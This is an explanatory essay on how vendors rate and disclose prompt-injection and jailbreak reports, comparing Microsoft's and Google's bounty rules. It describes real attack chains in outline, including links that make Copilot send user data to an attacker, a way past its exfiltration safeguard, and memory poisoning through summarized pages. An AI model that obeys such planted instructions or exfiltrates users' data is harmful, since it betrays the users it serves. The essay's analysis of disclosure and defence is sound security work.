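# Disclosure and severity rating of vulnerabilities in AI products, with prompt injection as the main example

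## How vulnerabilities are reported and rated, and why prompt injection fits badly

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can use to do harm, such as reading data without permission or taking over a machine. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling the product's maker (the vendor) about the weakness and eventually telling the public. Academics, security firms and independent researchers outside the vendor find many of these weaknesses. Many vendors run a bug bounty program, a standing offer to pay for valid reports within a stated scope, and platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd handle the reports for them. Most finders and vendors follow some form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the weakness privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed period.

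The companies that make chatbots and AI assistants took this practice over from the rest of the software industry, including its forms, reward tables and deadlines. It works well enough for bugs in an AI product's login page or billing code, but less well for prompt injection, which is text that a language model treats as instructions even though the text's source has no authority to give them. Researchers and vendors disagree about whether a given prompt injection is a vulnerability at all, how severe it is, and when the finder may talk about it. Comparing prompt injection with a conventional software bug helps show why.

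### An ordinary bug, from report to publication

Suppose a company sells catalogue software to public libraries, and a researcher notices that the search box has a flaw called SQL injection. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to databases. The catalogue software pastes whatever a visitor types into such a command, so a visitor who types the right text can add commands of their own.

CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that mediates between finders and vendors, lists six phases in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, adapted from an international standard: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The researcher has discovered the flaw and now reports it to the vendor privately, because the libraries have no defence yet and a public report would reach attackers as quickly as librarians. If the vendor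 doesn't answer, or if several vendors share the flaw, the researcher can bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

The vendor then triages the report, making a first assessment of whether it is valid and in scope and how severe it is. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, part of the software company's staff handbook, describes a fairly typical routine. Engineers try to reproduce the bug in a test space, even if HackerOne's staff have already validated it. They close duplicates and filter out reports that are out of scope or describe a feature rather than a bug. Only the remaining reports get a score and a severity.

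Reproducibility matters a lot in this process. In HackerOne's *Report States*, "Triaged" means that the vulnerability is live and reproducible. When the vendor can't reproduce a bug or see its impact, it asks the researcher for more information, and the report closes automatically after 30 days in that state. The library bug is easy to reproduce because the database carries out the extra command every time an engineer types the researcher's text into a test copy of the catalogue.

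Vendors use the severity rating to decide what to fix first and often to set the reward. Microsoft publishes the table it uses for Windows, which it calls a bug bar, and SQL injection appears in it more than once. If an anonymous attacker on the network can use SQL injection to run code on a server, the bug is Critical. If the attacker first has to log in and can then permanently alter a database in a common setup, it is Important. The lower ratings are Moderate and Low. The same coding mistake can therefore get different ratings, depending on who can exploit it and what they gain.

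A severity rating can also depend on how much the victim has to do. Microsoft treats clicking through a decision dialog as extensive user interaction, but clicking a link or previewing an email as normal behaviour. When a bug combines with an intended Microsoft feature to produce a worse result, Microsoft rates the bug by that result. This rule will matter for assistants when the harm comes through their ordinary features.

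Other vendors start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula for scoring severity from 0 to 10. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, calculates CVSS scores itself and uses them to set the severity levels in its advisories, according to its *Severity Levels for Security Issues*.

The library vendor's developers rewrite the search function so that the database receives the command and the visitor's text separately and never runs the text as a command. The researcher tries the attack again and fails, and the vendor marks the report "Resolved", which on HackerOne means the vulnerability is no longer reproducible. Anyone who finds a way around the fix has to file a new report.

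Before publication, the vendor obtains a CVE identifier, the bug's number in a public catalogue. The vendor's advisory, the researcher's write-up and a scanning tool may describe the bug differently, and the number lets readers see that all three refer to the same bug. Google (2015) wanted the first public mention of a vulnerability to include the identifier, to avoid confusion.

The vendor and researcher then publish the details, and the libraries install the update. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that hunts for vulnerabilities in widely used products, defends publishing the details of fixed bugs against the concern that this helps attackers. It argues that attackers work out the details from the patch anyway, while defenders rarely have the resources to do the same. Google has recently gone further with its own bounty program. Under the rules in *Expanding Transparency*, it will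 automatically publish reports submitted from December 2026 that earned $10,000 or more, no sooner than 30 days after the fix.

### The bottom of the scale

Many valid reports never lead to a fix. Bugcrowd's *Vulnerability Priority* sorts findings into five classes and defines each by example. P1, Critical, includes remote code execution and financial theft. P4, Low, covers bugs that affect single users and require some interaction or significant preconditions. P5, Informational, is the lowest class and covers weaknesses that nobody can exploit, as well as those that are "by design" or that the customer deems an acceptable business risk. In another description of the scale, Bugcrowd labels P5 accepted risk, includes "won't fix" vulnerabilities, and awards the researcher zero points.

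HackerOne's counterpart is "Informative", which serves much the same purpose, although it is a status for closing reports rather than a severity level. It means that the report contains valid information that requires no action. HackerOne notes that vendors often use it for out-of-scope submissions, for issues they have already listed as known, and to imply that they accept the risk. An Informative report does not change the researcher's reputation score, whereas a resolved report adds seven points and a "Not Applicable" one subtracts five. GitLab may also close a report as Informative when it judges that the researcher has in effect described a feature.

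An informational finding is a report that the vendor acknowledges as true but sees no security need to act on, and it usually earns no reward. The label covers several different judgements. The vendor may believe that nobody can exploit the issue, which the researcher could disprove with a better demonstration. Or the vendor may have decided to accept a risk to other people, and a better demonstration might not change that decision. A researcher whose report is marked "informative" may not learn which of these the vendor meant.

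The label also affects publication. Under the default setting in HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, a report that the vendor closed as Resolved, and only such a report, becomes public within 30 days once either side asks for publication and neither objects. Project Zero, by contrast, publishes the technical details and its own assessment of the vendor's answer when a vendor says it won't issue a patch. It reasons that a vendor who denies there is a vulnerability has also given up the argument for secrecy. Project Zero says this practice has noticeably improved vendors' triage of its reports, which is plausible, though the team is judging its own policy.

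Some flaws have no fixed severity rating. Bugcrowd's *Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy*, a public list of flaw types with suggested baseline ratings, marks certain entries "Varies" because their severity depends on context. Bugcrowd added language model flaws to the list only in December 2023 (Bugcrowd, 2023). Vendors and researchers have had decades to debate how to rate SQL injection, but only a few years to debate prompt injection.

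### Where the 90 days came from

A disclosure deadline is the number of days a finder waits after reporting a vulnerability before publishing it, whether or not a fix exists. Finders used to work without deadlines. Researchers who followed what was then called responsible disclosure told the vendor and waited for a fix. Supporters of the rival approach, full disclosure, published all the details immediately. They argued that attackers might already be using the bug and that publicity makes vendors hurry.

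Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) complained that some vendors invoked responsibility to put off fixes for years, while attackers found the same bugs with the same tools. Google proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical bug in widely deployed software. It also wanted deadlines to fit the complexity of the fix. For example, a design error needs more time than a simple memory bug. This qualification matters for prompt injection, which has much more in common with the design error.

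Project Zero started in 2014 with a strict 90-day disclosure deadline and soon drew complaints from vendors and other researchers, according to iTnews' *Google's Project Zero firms up 90-day disclosure policy*. In February 2015, Google extended the deadline to the rest of the company. Google called 90 days "middle-of-the-road". CERT allowed 45 days, Yahoo 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers, 120. Google also added a 14-day grace period for vendors who had a patch scheduled.

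The better argument for the deadline was that vendors mostly met it. By early 2015, vendors had fixed 154 bugs reported by Google Project Zero, 85% of them within 90 days. That figure leaves out bugs they hadn't yet fixed, so it somewhat overstates how often they met the deadline. A later count is more convincing. By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 vulnerabilities under the 90-day rule and had published only 95 of them without a patch. The team says that before it had deadlines, many fixes took over six months and some never came.

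Other finders adopted the 90-day deadline. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, its policy for bugs that its models find in other people's software, still called 90 days the industry standard. The standard is a convention and isn't binding. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves the timeline open by default, and in November 2026 Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic explained that the old policies had assumed that bugs would be fixed at human speed and that a second party was unlikely to find the same bug.

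Those are assumptions about speed. The convention also rests on three that concern the bug itself, and the library example satisfies all of them without anyone having to think about it:

- There is a defined fault. The developers can point to the lines of the search function that are wrong.
- There is a reproducible test. The same text produces the same result, so both sides can agree that the bug exists and, later, that it has gone.
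- There is a patch that ends the problem. After the update, the search box is safe from this bug.

The third has always been a little less solid than it looks. Project Zero has often gone back and forth with a vendor several times before they agreed on whether a bug was fixed, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The team expects the question to get harder as vendors try remedies other than patches. Still, these are minor problems for ordinary software, because most of the time someone can rerun the test to see whether the bug is fixed.

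### Why a language model confuses instructions with data

The repaired library database receives commands and visitors' text separately, so it cannot run the text as a command. A language model's computation has no such strict division. The developer's standing instructions, the user's question and the web page or email that the assistant has fetched all arrive as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the model computes each next token of its answer from the whole sequence. Developers mark which part came from whom, and they train models to give the developer's and the user's words precedence over anyone else's. But the marks are also tokens in the sequence, and training produces only a tendency, which can hold in thousands of familiar cases and fail in an unusual one.

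The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, drew this contrast in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which calls language models "inherently confusable". Defences against SQL injection enforce a separation between data and instructions. ADS Group's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) relays the agency's warning that, because models have no such separation, developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection in the way they can SQL injection. This judgement applies to current language models, and a different design might overturn it. For now, a vendor who receives a prompt injection report can't do what the library vendor did.

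The vendor can limit the damage. The NCSC recommends non-AI safeguards that restrict what the system can do, instead of relying on filters to keep malicious text away from the model. If the model can call tools, the agency reasons, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. An AI product that can take actions through tools, such as sending email, browsing or running code, is called an agent. The more an agent can do, the more an attacker can gain from a successful injection, so the same injected sentence might be harmless in one product and disastrous in another.

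### Prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks

People use these terms loosely, and much of the disagreement over severity starts there.

Prompt injection is the general term for giving a model instructions without the authority to do so. For example, a customer injects a prompt by typing text into a shop's support chatbot to override the shop's own instructions. Every prompt injection breaks the assumption that a patch ends the problem. The vendor can train the model to resist the reported wording or block it with a filter, but a different wording may work because the model can still treat unauthorized text as instructions to follow. HackerOne uses "resolved" to mean no longer reproducible, which for a prompt injection may mean only that the reported text has stopped working.

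In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places text in content that the model reads for a user, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. The attacker never talks to the assistant directly, and the user doesn't see the attack coming. Reports of these attacks also lack a reproducible test, because the outcome depends on what the user asked, what else the assistant was reading, and chance, since models usually choose their words with some randomness. An attack that worked for the researcher may fail for the vendor's engineer even though nobody has fixed anything. A success rate over many attempts would be a better test, but a triage process built around whether staff can reproduce a bug has no obvious place for one.

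The assumption of a defined fault fits better here. The model's confusion can't be traced to a line of code, but a vendor can often identify the route that makes it exploitable, and can close that route. In this case, the assistant accepts mail from strangers, can read private files, and can send data out.

A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to break its own content rules, usually in that user's own session. The user is entitled to instruct the model but asks for something the developer has forbidden. Jailbreaks don't fit the assumption that a vulnerability is a defined fault, because the failure is a breach of the developer's content policy, and another developer might permit the same output. Like prompt injections, they are often hard to patch, since rewording the prompt can get around a block. They may be easier to reproduce than prompt injections, because the user controls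 the whole conversation.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "flaw" as any set of conditions that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A jailbreak is plainly a flaw in that sense, but vendors have tended to deny that it is also a security vulnerability. In a vulnerability note for CERT/CC, Christopher Cullen records how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, answered a report in March 2025. The reporter had apparently got the model to reveal internal parameters and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). DeepSeek replied that the model had made them up, so nothing had leaked, and that this was a "traditional jailbreak attack", not an "architectural-level vulnerability". An outsider can hardly check such an answer, whereas a record stolen from the library database can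 be checked against the table.

### Three findings

Three invented findings show how far apart these cases lie, and they give a common measure for the vendors' rules.

In Finding A, a user gets a chatbot to break its content rules. The user is logged in to their own account and reaches nobody else's data. This is a jailbreak, and the harm depends on what the chatbot wrote, which could be anything from a rude poem to dangerous instructions. A report of it may never receive a severity rating. Anthropic's bug bounty rules on HackerOne, for example, put jailbreaks and harmful content out of scope and send them to a separate email address, where the company still asks for enough detail to replicate the issue.

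Finding B is an indirect prompt injection, in which someone has placed text in a web page that makes an assistant distort its summary of that page. For example, a user asks whether a heater is any good, and the answer leaves out the safety recall. The assistant can only read the page and write an answer, so it takes no other action and no data leaves the user's account. Unlike Finding A, Finding B has a victim who did nothing wrong, but the harm occurs only if the user believes the summary and acts on it. The attack is also hard to tell from an ordinary mistake, since assistants sometimes leave out the recall without planted text. To be sure of the cause, the vendor would have to have the assistant answer the question many times with the planted text in the page and many times without it.

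Finding C concerns an agent with access to its user's mailbox. An attacker emails the user, the agent treats part of the email as instructions, and it sends private messages from the mailbox to the attacker, which is called data exfiltration. The attack is zero-click, meaning that it succeeds without the victim opening or approving anything. Finding C rests on the same confusion as Finding B, but it looks far more like the library bug because it has an outside attacker, a victim and stolen data that an investigator can find in the attacker's inbox. Microsoft's bug bar for Windows servers already seems to cover the result, since it rates the covert collection of personal information as Important. Finding C differs from the library bug in how it can be fixed. The vendor can close this route by stopping the agent from sending mail without its user's approval, but the model will be just as easy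 to confuse when the next email arrives.

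## Microsoft's severity table for AI systems

Microsoft's bug bar for Windows servers can be used to rate the stolen mail in Finding C, but it has no entry for the attack method, a sentence in an email. Microsoft announced a separate table for AI systems on 8 August 2023, in a blog post titled *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. The table supplemented the older bug bars, and Microsoft wanted new entries only for attacks that work through the model or its training. Copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from a badly configured storage account is still information disclosure, and a flaw that makes a model answer slowly is still denial of service.

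Microsoft's severity table sorted attacks on AI systems into three categories. Inference manipulation, which includes prompt injection, changes the model's response to a single request without changing the model itself. Model manipulation tampers with the model during training. Inferential information disclosure means working out private information, such as a training record or another user's question, from the model's answers.

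Microsoft's existing bug bar for online services rates most ordinary web flaws by the sensitivity of the data they expose, from Public up to Highly Confidential. SQL injection is Critical if it gives the attacker higher privileges in another customer's organization, and Important if it does so only within the attacker's own. The AI table uses the same data classes for inferential disclosure, so extracting another user's input is Important if the input is confidential and Low if it was already public. But an injected instruction may expose no data, so Microsoft needed a different test for prompt injection.

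### From "command injection" to "prompt injection"

In 2023, Microsoft rated severity mainly by who received the altered response. It called the row "command injection" at the time, and said it chose the name to make clear that getting text into a prompt is not a vulnerability in itself. Injecting a command that made the model perform a completely different task counted, but injecting irrelevant information did not. The name also covered commands that aren't text, such as a specially crafted image.

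Microsoft's current table uses the more familiar name and a different test. The earlier wording in the comparison below comes from the 2023 announcement, which explained the table in prose.

| | August 2023 | Current table |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Command injection | Prompt injection |
| What the injected instructions must do | Substantially change the model's behaviour | Cause unintended output with "a specific security impact" |
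| What raises the severity | Other users see the altered response, or it feeds into decisions that affect them | The attacker takes another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf |
| An altered response and nothing more | Out of scope if only the attacker sees it; a vulnerability if other users do | "Content-related issue", with no severity class |
| Extracting the system prompt | Severity depends on how confidential the prompt is | Not in scope |

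The fourth row of the comparison matters most for Finding B, the web page that makes an assistant leave out a heater's safety recall. Under the 2023 test, there was a good case for calling this a vulnerability, because a stranger had manipulated a response that another user then saw. The vendor could still have argued that leaving out one fact isn't a substantial change in behaviour. The vendor doesn't need that argument under the current test, because influencing the output is no longer enough for a security rating, however large the influence.

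The old test still applies in another part of the current table. If an attacker poisons a model by adding bad records to its training data, Microsoft rates the flaw Critical when the model generates content that other users see directly, and Low when only the attacker sees it. An attacker who hides the heater's recall by poisoning the training data has therefore exploited a Critical vulnerability, while one who hides it by planting text in a web page has caused a content issue. A poisoned model can mislead everyone who uses it, whereas the planted text misleads only people who ask about that page. That difference would justify a lower rating for the planted text, but it doesn't obviously justify having no rating.

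Andrew Paverd, the Microsoft researcher whose username appears on the 2023 announcement, discussed the table in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024). He said that Microsoft looks at what an attacker can do through the injection. Microsoft would immediately address harm to other users, he said, but an AI that behaves slightly differently might not qualify for a bounty. Asked for noteworthy reports, he cited injections that send private data to the attacker. The current row puts such cases at the top.

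There is also a practical argument for the narrower row. Microsoft (2025) acknowledges that indirect prompt injection is a risk whenever an attacker controls part of a model's input, and that even a plain text file can carry one. If an altered answer were a vulnerability by itself, every assistant that summarizes strangers' writing would have a vulnerability that no patch could fix, and Microsoft would have to leave thousands of such reports open or falsely mark them as fixed.

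### The current ratings and the bounty

In Microsoft's table, a prompt injection vulnerability is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. It is Important if the victim has to do something, such as click once or more. For the third case, influencing or manipulating the output, the severity column contains only the words "Content-related issue". The table has no Moderate or Low rating for prompt injection.

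Microsoft assesses content-related issues separately, under its principles for responsible AI, and gives them no severity rating. Researchers can still report these issues through the security team's portal by choosing "AI derived harm" as the impact, but the reports don't join the queue that Microsoft orders by severity.

Extracting a system prompt is now out of scope and earns no bounty, whatever the prompt contains. A leak of another user's confidential input is still rated Important. Excluding system prompts reverses both the 2023 table and Microsoft's first AI bounty program, which opened in October 2023 and invited researchers to reveal the Bing chatbot's internal workings and prompts, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft announces AI bug bounty program*. The reasoning is probably that if a product is safe only as long as nobody reads its instructions, the weakness lies in whatever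 those instructions were protecting.

Whether researchers can claim a bounty depends on the table's severity ratings. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of its Copilot assistant, pays $100 to $30,000 for vulnerabilities rated Critical, Important or Moderate. It normally pays nothing for leaked system prompts, content-related issues, or prompt injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker. It also excludes types of flaw for which Microsoft is already investigating a broad mitigation, which could include many prompt injections.

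For inference manipulation, a complete report earns $8,000 if the flaw is Critical, $4,000 if it is Important and $1,000 if it is Moderate. Microsoft extended the program to Moderate flaws in February 2025. The prompt injection row has no Moderate rating, so it isn't clear which injections would earn the $1,000, though Microsoft reserves the right to classify anything the table doesn't cover. A Critical SQL injection earns $20,000 and a Critical information disclosure earns $12,000. If one report qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays the highest, so a researcher who steals data through an injected prompt would earn more if Microsoft also counted the theft as information disclosure.

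A report must also be reproducible on the latest version of the product, which is a problem for an attack that works only some of the time. Microsoft asks researchers to include the conversation's ID, which lets its engineers look up the exchange in which the attack worked. According to the severity table, Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but the table sets no minimum success rate for injections. An attack that empties a mailbox in one attempt in fifty could be rated Critical or fail at the first step of triage, depending on how many times an engineer tries it.

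### Rating the three findings

Finding A, the jailbreak in the user's own account, gets no severity rating because it affects nobody else. Microsoft argues in its guidance on jailbreaks that a jailbreak is a technique, so the severity rating should apply to its result and not to the jailbreak itself. Microsoft treats a rude poem as a content issue, but if the same jailbreak gave access to another person's files, it would rate that access.

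Finding B also counts as a content-related issue, which is harder to accept because a stranger has deceived the shopper through Microsoft's product. Microsoft (2026) describes nearly the same situation in its own security guidance. An analyst opens a crafted link, an AI summarizer reads a hidden instruction in it, and the summary is biased. No data leaves and the assistant takes no action, yet Microsoft warns that such an injection "can still have meaningful effects" on a company's decisions, and stresses that the analyst did nothing unsafe.

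Attempts to do this already happen outside laboratories. Microsoft found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button sent the visitor's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and warned that biased recommendations could affect decisions about health, finance and security. These figures count attempts, whether or not they worked, and Microsoft has added defences to Copilot. Still, these companies evidently thought a biased answer was worth an attack.

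The hidden text in these buttons is meant to write something into the assistant's memory, where it could slant answers for months. The table doesn't define "privileged actions", so Microsoft could defend rating this as a privileged action on behalf of another user, and therefore Important given the click, or as merely influencing the output.

The older bug bar for online services makes the treatment of Finding B look even stranger. Its examples of Moderate flaws, which Microsoft offers for reference only, include tampering that can only make cosmetic changes to a user interface and a flaw that lets an attacker add a personal note to someone's account. By those standards, removing a safety recall from an answer should rate at least Moderate. A web form is far easier to repair than a language model's judgement, which is a reason to fix it first, but the table is supposed to measure severity.

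Microsoft sometimes rates an alteration as serious even when no data is stolen. In a CVE entry for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, listed by the vulnerability tracker Intruder, Microsoft reports that an outside attacker could tamper with something over the network. It scores the flaw 7.5 out of 10 (High), with no loss of confidential data. The entry gives no detail of what the attacker could alter, so it doesn't establish whether a distorted answer would ever count as tampering.

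Finding C is the easiest to rate because it qualifies as Critical on two grounds. Without any action from the victim, the agent sends private messages to the attacker, and sending mail is itself an action on the victim's behalf. The rating doesn't depend on what the messages contain, so a stolen lunch invitation and a stolen medical report would both be Critical, although the bug bar for online services would rate them differently. This hardly matters for a mailbox, since an attacker who can take one message can usually take the rest.

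### One click: the Reprompt attack

If the victim of Finding C has to click a link before the agent leaks any information, the rating falls from Critical to Important. In January 2026 the security firm Varonis published a real attack of this kind on the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) explains that a web link to Copilot can contain a question that the assistant answers as soon as the page opens, as if the user had typed it. An attacker could put instructions in such a link and send it to someone who was logged in to Copilot. After one click, Copilot began sending the victim's information to the attacker's server, which replied with further instructions.

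Copilot's safeguards against leaking data covered only its first request to an outside address, and Varonis found a way to send the data out in a later one. The data an attacker could reach included the user's name and location, a summary of the last conversation and the files opened that day. The theft could continue after the victim closed the chat. Companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected.

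Under a literal reading of Microsoft's table, Reprompt is Important rather than Critical because it requires a click. That difference would halve the reward for inference manipulation, from $8,000 to $4,000. BeyondMachines, a security news site, called Reprompt critical, and Varonis itself counts it among a "broader class of critical AI assistant vulnerabilities", but neither was applying Microsoft's table.

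Rating an attack one class lower because it needs a click makes sense when the click gives the victim a chance to notice that something is wrong. Reprompt gave the victim little to notice, because the link led to a genuine Microsoft address and the victim never had to type anything. Ordinary users also click links dozens of times a day, and Microsoft's own bug bar for Windows treats clicking one as normal behaviour. But the attacker still had to reach each victim and persuade them to click while logged in, and many people would have deleted the message, so the lower rating is defensible.

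The table is also vague about what else counts as interaction. Its examples are "zero click" and "one or more clicks", and neither quite describes a user who sets off an attack by asking for a summary of the morning's mail, without clicking on anything suspicious. Varonis points out that EchoLeak, an earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, had to wait for the user to ask Copilot something, while Reprompt did not.

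Varonis reported Reprompt on 31 August 2025, according to BeyondMachines, and Windows Central (2026) reports that Microsoft had patched it by 13 January 2026. That is 135 days, 1.5 times the usual 90-day deadline. Varonis withheld its account until the patch was out, so users of the consumer product had no public warning from Varonis about such links during those months.

### The reports Microsoft closed in January 2026

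About a week before the Reprompt patch, a security engineer named John Russell publicly disclosed four issues in Copilot. Secondhand accounts by TecnetOne, a technology company, and HackingPassion, a security blog, together list direct and indirect prompt injection that exposed the system prompt, a way around the limits on which files a user may upload, and command execution in Copilot's sandbox, an isolated space where the assistant can run code. Microsoft had closed the cases because, in words HackingPassion attributes to it, they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

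Microsoft's published rules support most of this. They explicitly put the system prompt out of scope. A user who gets a forbidden type of file into their own session has broken a product rule but hasn't affected anyone else. Neither has a user who runs commands that stay inside a sandbox, an isolated space designed to keep unwanted code from doing damage. Nothing in either account suggests that Russell reached another customer's data, which would have made the reports hard to close.

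So the dispute is more about whether Microsoft's rules are right than whether Microsoft followed them. I think a flaw can be both a real threat and a known limitation of language models, though TecnetOne presents these as alternatives. Microsoft's table is consistent with this, since it rates a known limitation as Critical once an attacker can use it to read someone's mail. Russell's critics and supporters could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about the closure, because the supporters are thinking of what an attacker might add later.

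### When a small finding is one step in a longer attack

Rating by impact settles some arguments because the vendor and researcher can look at what the attacker got, even if they disagree about whether the model's mistake is a bug or whether anyone could fix it. Researchers can get a higher severity rating by showing that data leaves the system or that the assistant takes action. This pushes them to build more complete attacks than they would need to prove that a flaw exists.

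The table is harder to apply when a researcher has only part of an attack. In 2026 Varonis published SearchLeak, a chain of three weaknesses in the business version of Copilot. None of the three was very worrying alone, according to CPO Magazine's *"SearchLeak" Copilot Vulnerability Chain*, but together they let an attacker steal data, and Microsoft rated the chain Critical. One of the three was an instruction carried in a link, as in Reprompt. If SearchLeak also needed a click, a strict reading of the table would have made it Important, so Microsoft seems willing to give a higher rating than its table does when the data theft is serious enough.

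Microsoft handled SearchLeak well because Varonis reported all three weaknesses together. Microsoft's rule for Windows bugs that combine with intended features would help in a similar way, but only if someone knows about the combination. If three researchers had each found and reported one weakness, Microsoft might have closed all three reports, correctly under its rules, and left the route to the data open.

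CoSnitch, another Varonis discovery, shows how findings that look like Russell's can matter. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, the researchers got into Copilot by repeatedly asking it questions about itself. This is close to extracting a system prompt, though not necessarily the same. Another part of the chain used a web page that, when Copilot summarized it, placed the attacker's instructions in the victim's permanent Copilot memory, where they survived even a password change. That part begins exactly like Finding B. The attack could reach the contents of emails, stored files and calendar entries. Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, the month before the argument over Russell's reports.

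The sandbox has a similar history. In July 2026, Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* described an attack that began with a malicious document and escaped the isolation of Copilot's code-execution environment. A claim that commands stay in the sandbox therefore applies only to the product as it was on a particular day. The attack doesn't prove that Russell had found the same weakness, or that Microsoft was wrong to close his report on the evidence it had.

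Microsoft can reply that it doesn't have to fix every step. An attack that needs three weaknesses fails if any one of them is fixed, and the best one to fix is usually the route by which data gets out, since new wordings can always make the injection work again. The NCSC similarly advises restricting what the system can do. If Microsoft rated every possible first step as though the rest of the attack existed, nearly every injection would be Critical and the ratings would no longer help anyone decide what to fix first.

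That is a good reason not to rate Russell's findings as Critical, but a weaker reason to leave them unrated. Rating injections Low or Moderate when they reliably take over an assistant but don't yet reach any data would keep them in the same queue as other security flaws. Engineers could then reassess them when the assistant gains a memory, a mailbox or a new way to send data out. Under the present table, a finding can go from unrated to Critical because Microsoft has added a feature, without any new flaw in the model or new report from the original finder.

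## Google's reward rules for AI products

Microsoft gives a misleading answer no severity rating if the attacker has gained neither data nor control. Google had a category for such reports years before it launched its Gemini assistant, because it pays for reports of what it calls abuse risks as well as security vulnerabilities. When it started rewarding reports about generative AI in October 2023, it put them under its abuse program. Google's rules set reward amounts instead of classes such as Critical or Important, so the size of the reward is the closest equivalent to a severity rating.

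### Security vulnerabilities and abuse risks

Google's *What is an abuse risk?* defines an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. For example, a social network may let people upload their contacts to see which friends have joined. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer can use the same feature to build a large database of users. The code works as intended and the company wants to keep the feature, so it adds a quota. A security vulnerability, by contrast, is a loophole that the company has to fix.

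*Expanding our Vulnerability Reward Program to combat platform abuse* (Brown and Henson, 2018) formally invited reports of techniques for getting around Google's defences against abuse, fraud and spam. Google had already rewarded some of these reports over the previous two years. By the time Google (2020) revised the rewards, its panels were weighing both the severity of an abuse risk and the number of users it affected.

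Google staff first classify each report as a security vulnerability, a significant abuse risk or a non-issue. An abuse risk is significant only if an attacker can repeat it at scale or if it affects privacy. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* give the example of Google Maps, where a technique for shifting a listing's rating with a large number of undetected fake reviews qualifies, but a report that one business has fake reviews does not.

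Google set rewards using a grid of impact and probability. An attack rated high on both earned up to $13,337, one rated medium on both earned $1,337, and one rated low on both earned only a mention in Google's hall of fame. To estimate probability, Google considered whether the attacker needed prior access to the victim's account and whether the victim was likely to notice.

Prompt injection fits the definition of an abuse risk fairly well, because reading a user's email is a feature and the practical remedy is to add a protection around it. But security teams have always treated the theft of a mailbox as a vulnerability. A report can have the cause of an abuse risk and the effect of a security vulnerability, so the choice of category is somewhat arbitrary.

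### What the 2023 criteria covered

Google based its AI criteria on attacks that its red team, the staff who test its products by attacking them, considered realistic. The new rewards also carried out voluntary commitments it had made at the White House that July, according to Google's announcement, reproduced in Dark Reading's *Establishing reward criteria for reporting bugs in AI products*.

The criteria covered two kinds of prompt injection. In one, an injection the victim can't see changes the victim's account or assets. In the other, the attacker injects text into a tool whose response is used to make decisions that directly affect users. Google accepted the extraction of a system prompt only if the prompt contained sensitive information. It excluded forbidden, misleading or false content that users generate in their own sessions, and harmful uses of AI that were already possible with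 other tools. Both exclusions applied to a jailbreak that produced dangerous instructions anyone could find online.

Neither kind of prompt injection on the list clearly included data theft, the most valuable thing an attacker could do with an assistant. An assistant that quietly copies a private email to an attacker has not necessarily changed the victim's account. Such a report could still qualify under a general clause for any behaviour that clearly met Google's normal standards, and a panel would very likely have accepted it.

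### Three reasons for leaving out jailbreaks

A year later, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explained why jailbreaks were out of scope, while acknowledging that they do real harm. Vendors sometimes treat jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection as the same problem, so it is worth checking whether Google's reasons also apply to indirect prompt injection.

Jailbreaks typically affect the user's own session, which makes their impact on users hard to assess. This difficulty doesn't apply to indirect prompt injection, because the attacker and the victim are different people and the impact is whatever the attacker takes from the victim or does to them.

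Google also had no good way to recognise duplicate jailbreak reports. It pays only the first person to report a bug, and two jailbreaks with different wording might exploit the same weakness or separate ones. For indirect prompt injections, staff can compare the route each attack takes instead of its wording. If two emails make an assistant send a mailbox's contents to a website by the same means, the second report is a duplicate, however different the emails look.

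Google's third concern was that a model might have infinitely many jailbreaks, which could make it infeasible to mitigate them all. The same may be true of indirect prompt injections, so vendors have good reason not to pay for each new wording. This doesn't justify refusing a report of a new route, though, because the vendor can close the route.

Google regarded the exclusion as an open question. It planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and recognise duplicates.

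### Reports that engineers can't reproduce

Reports of both jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections are hard to reproduce. Google found that even a well-written report with a clear video sometimes wasn't enough to reproduce the problem. Closely related models respond differently to the same text. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a product, can vary between settings and over time, so a problem may disappear and come back. Any model's answers also vary randomly.

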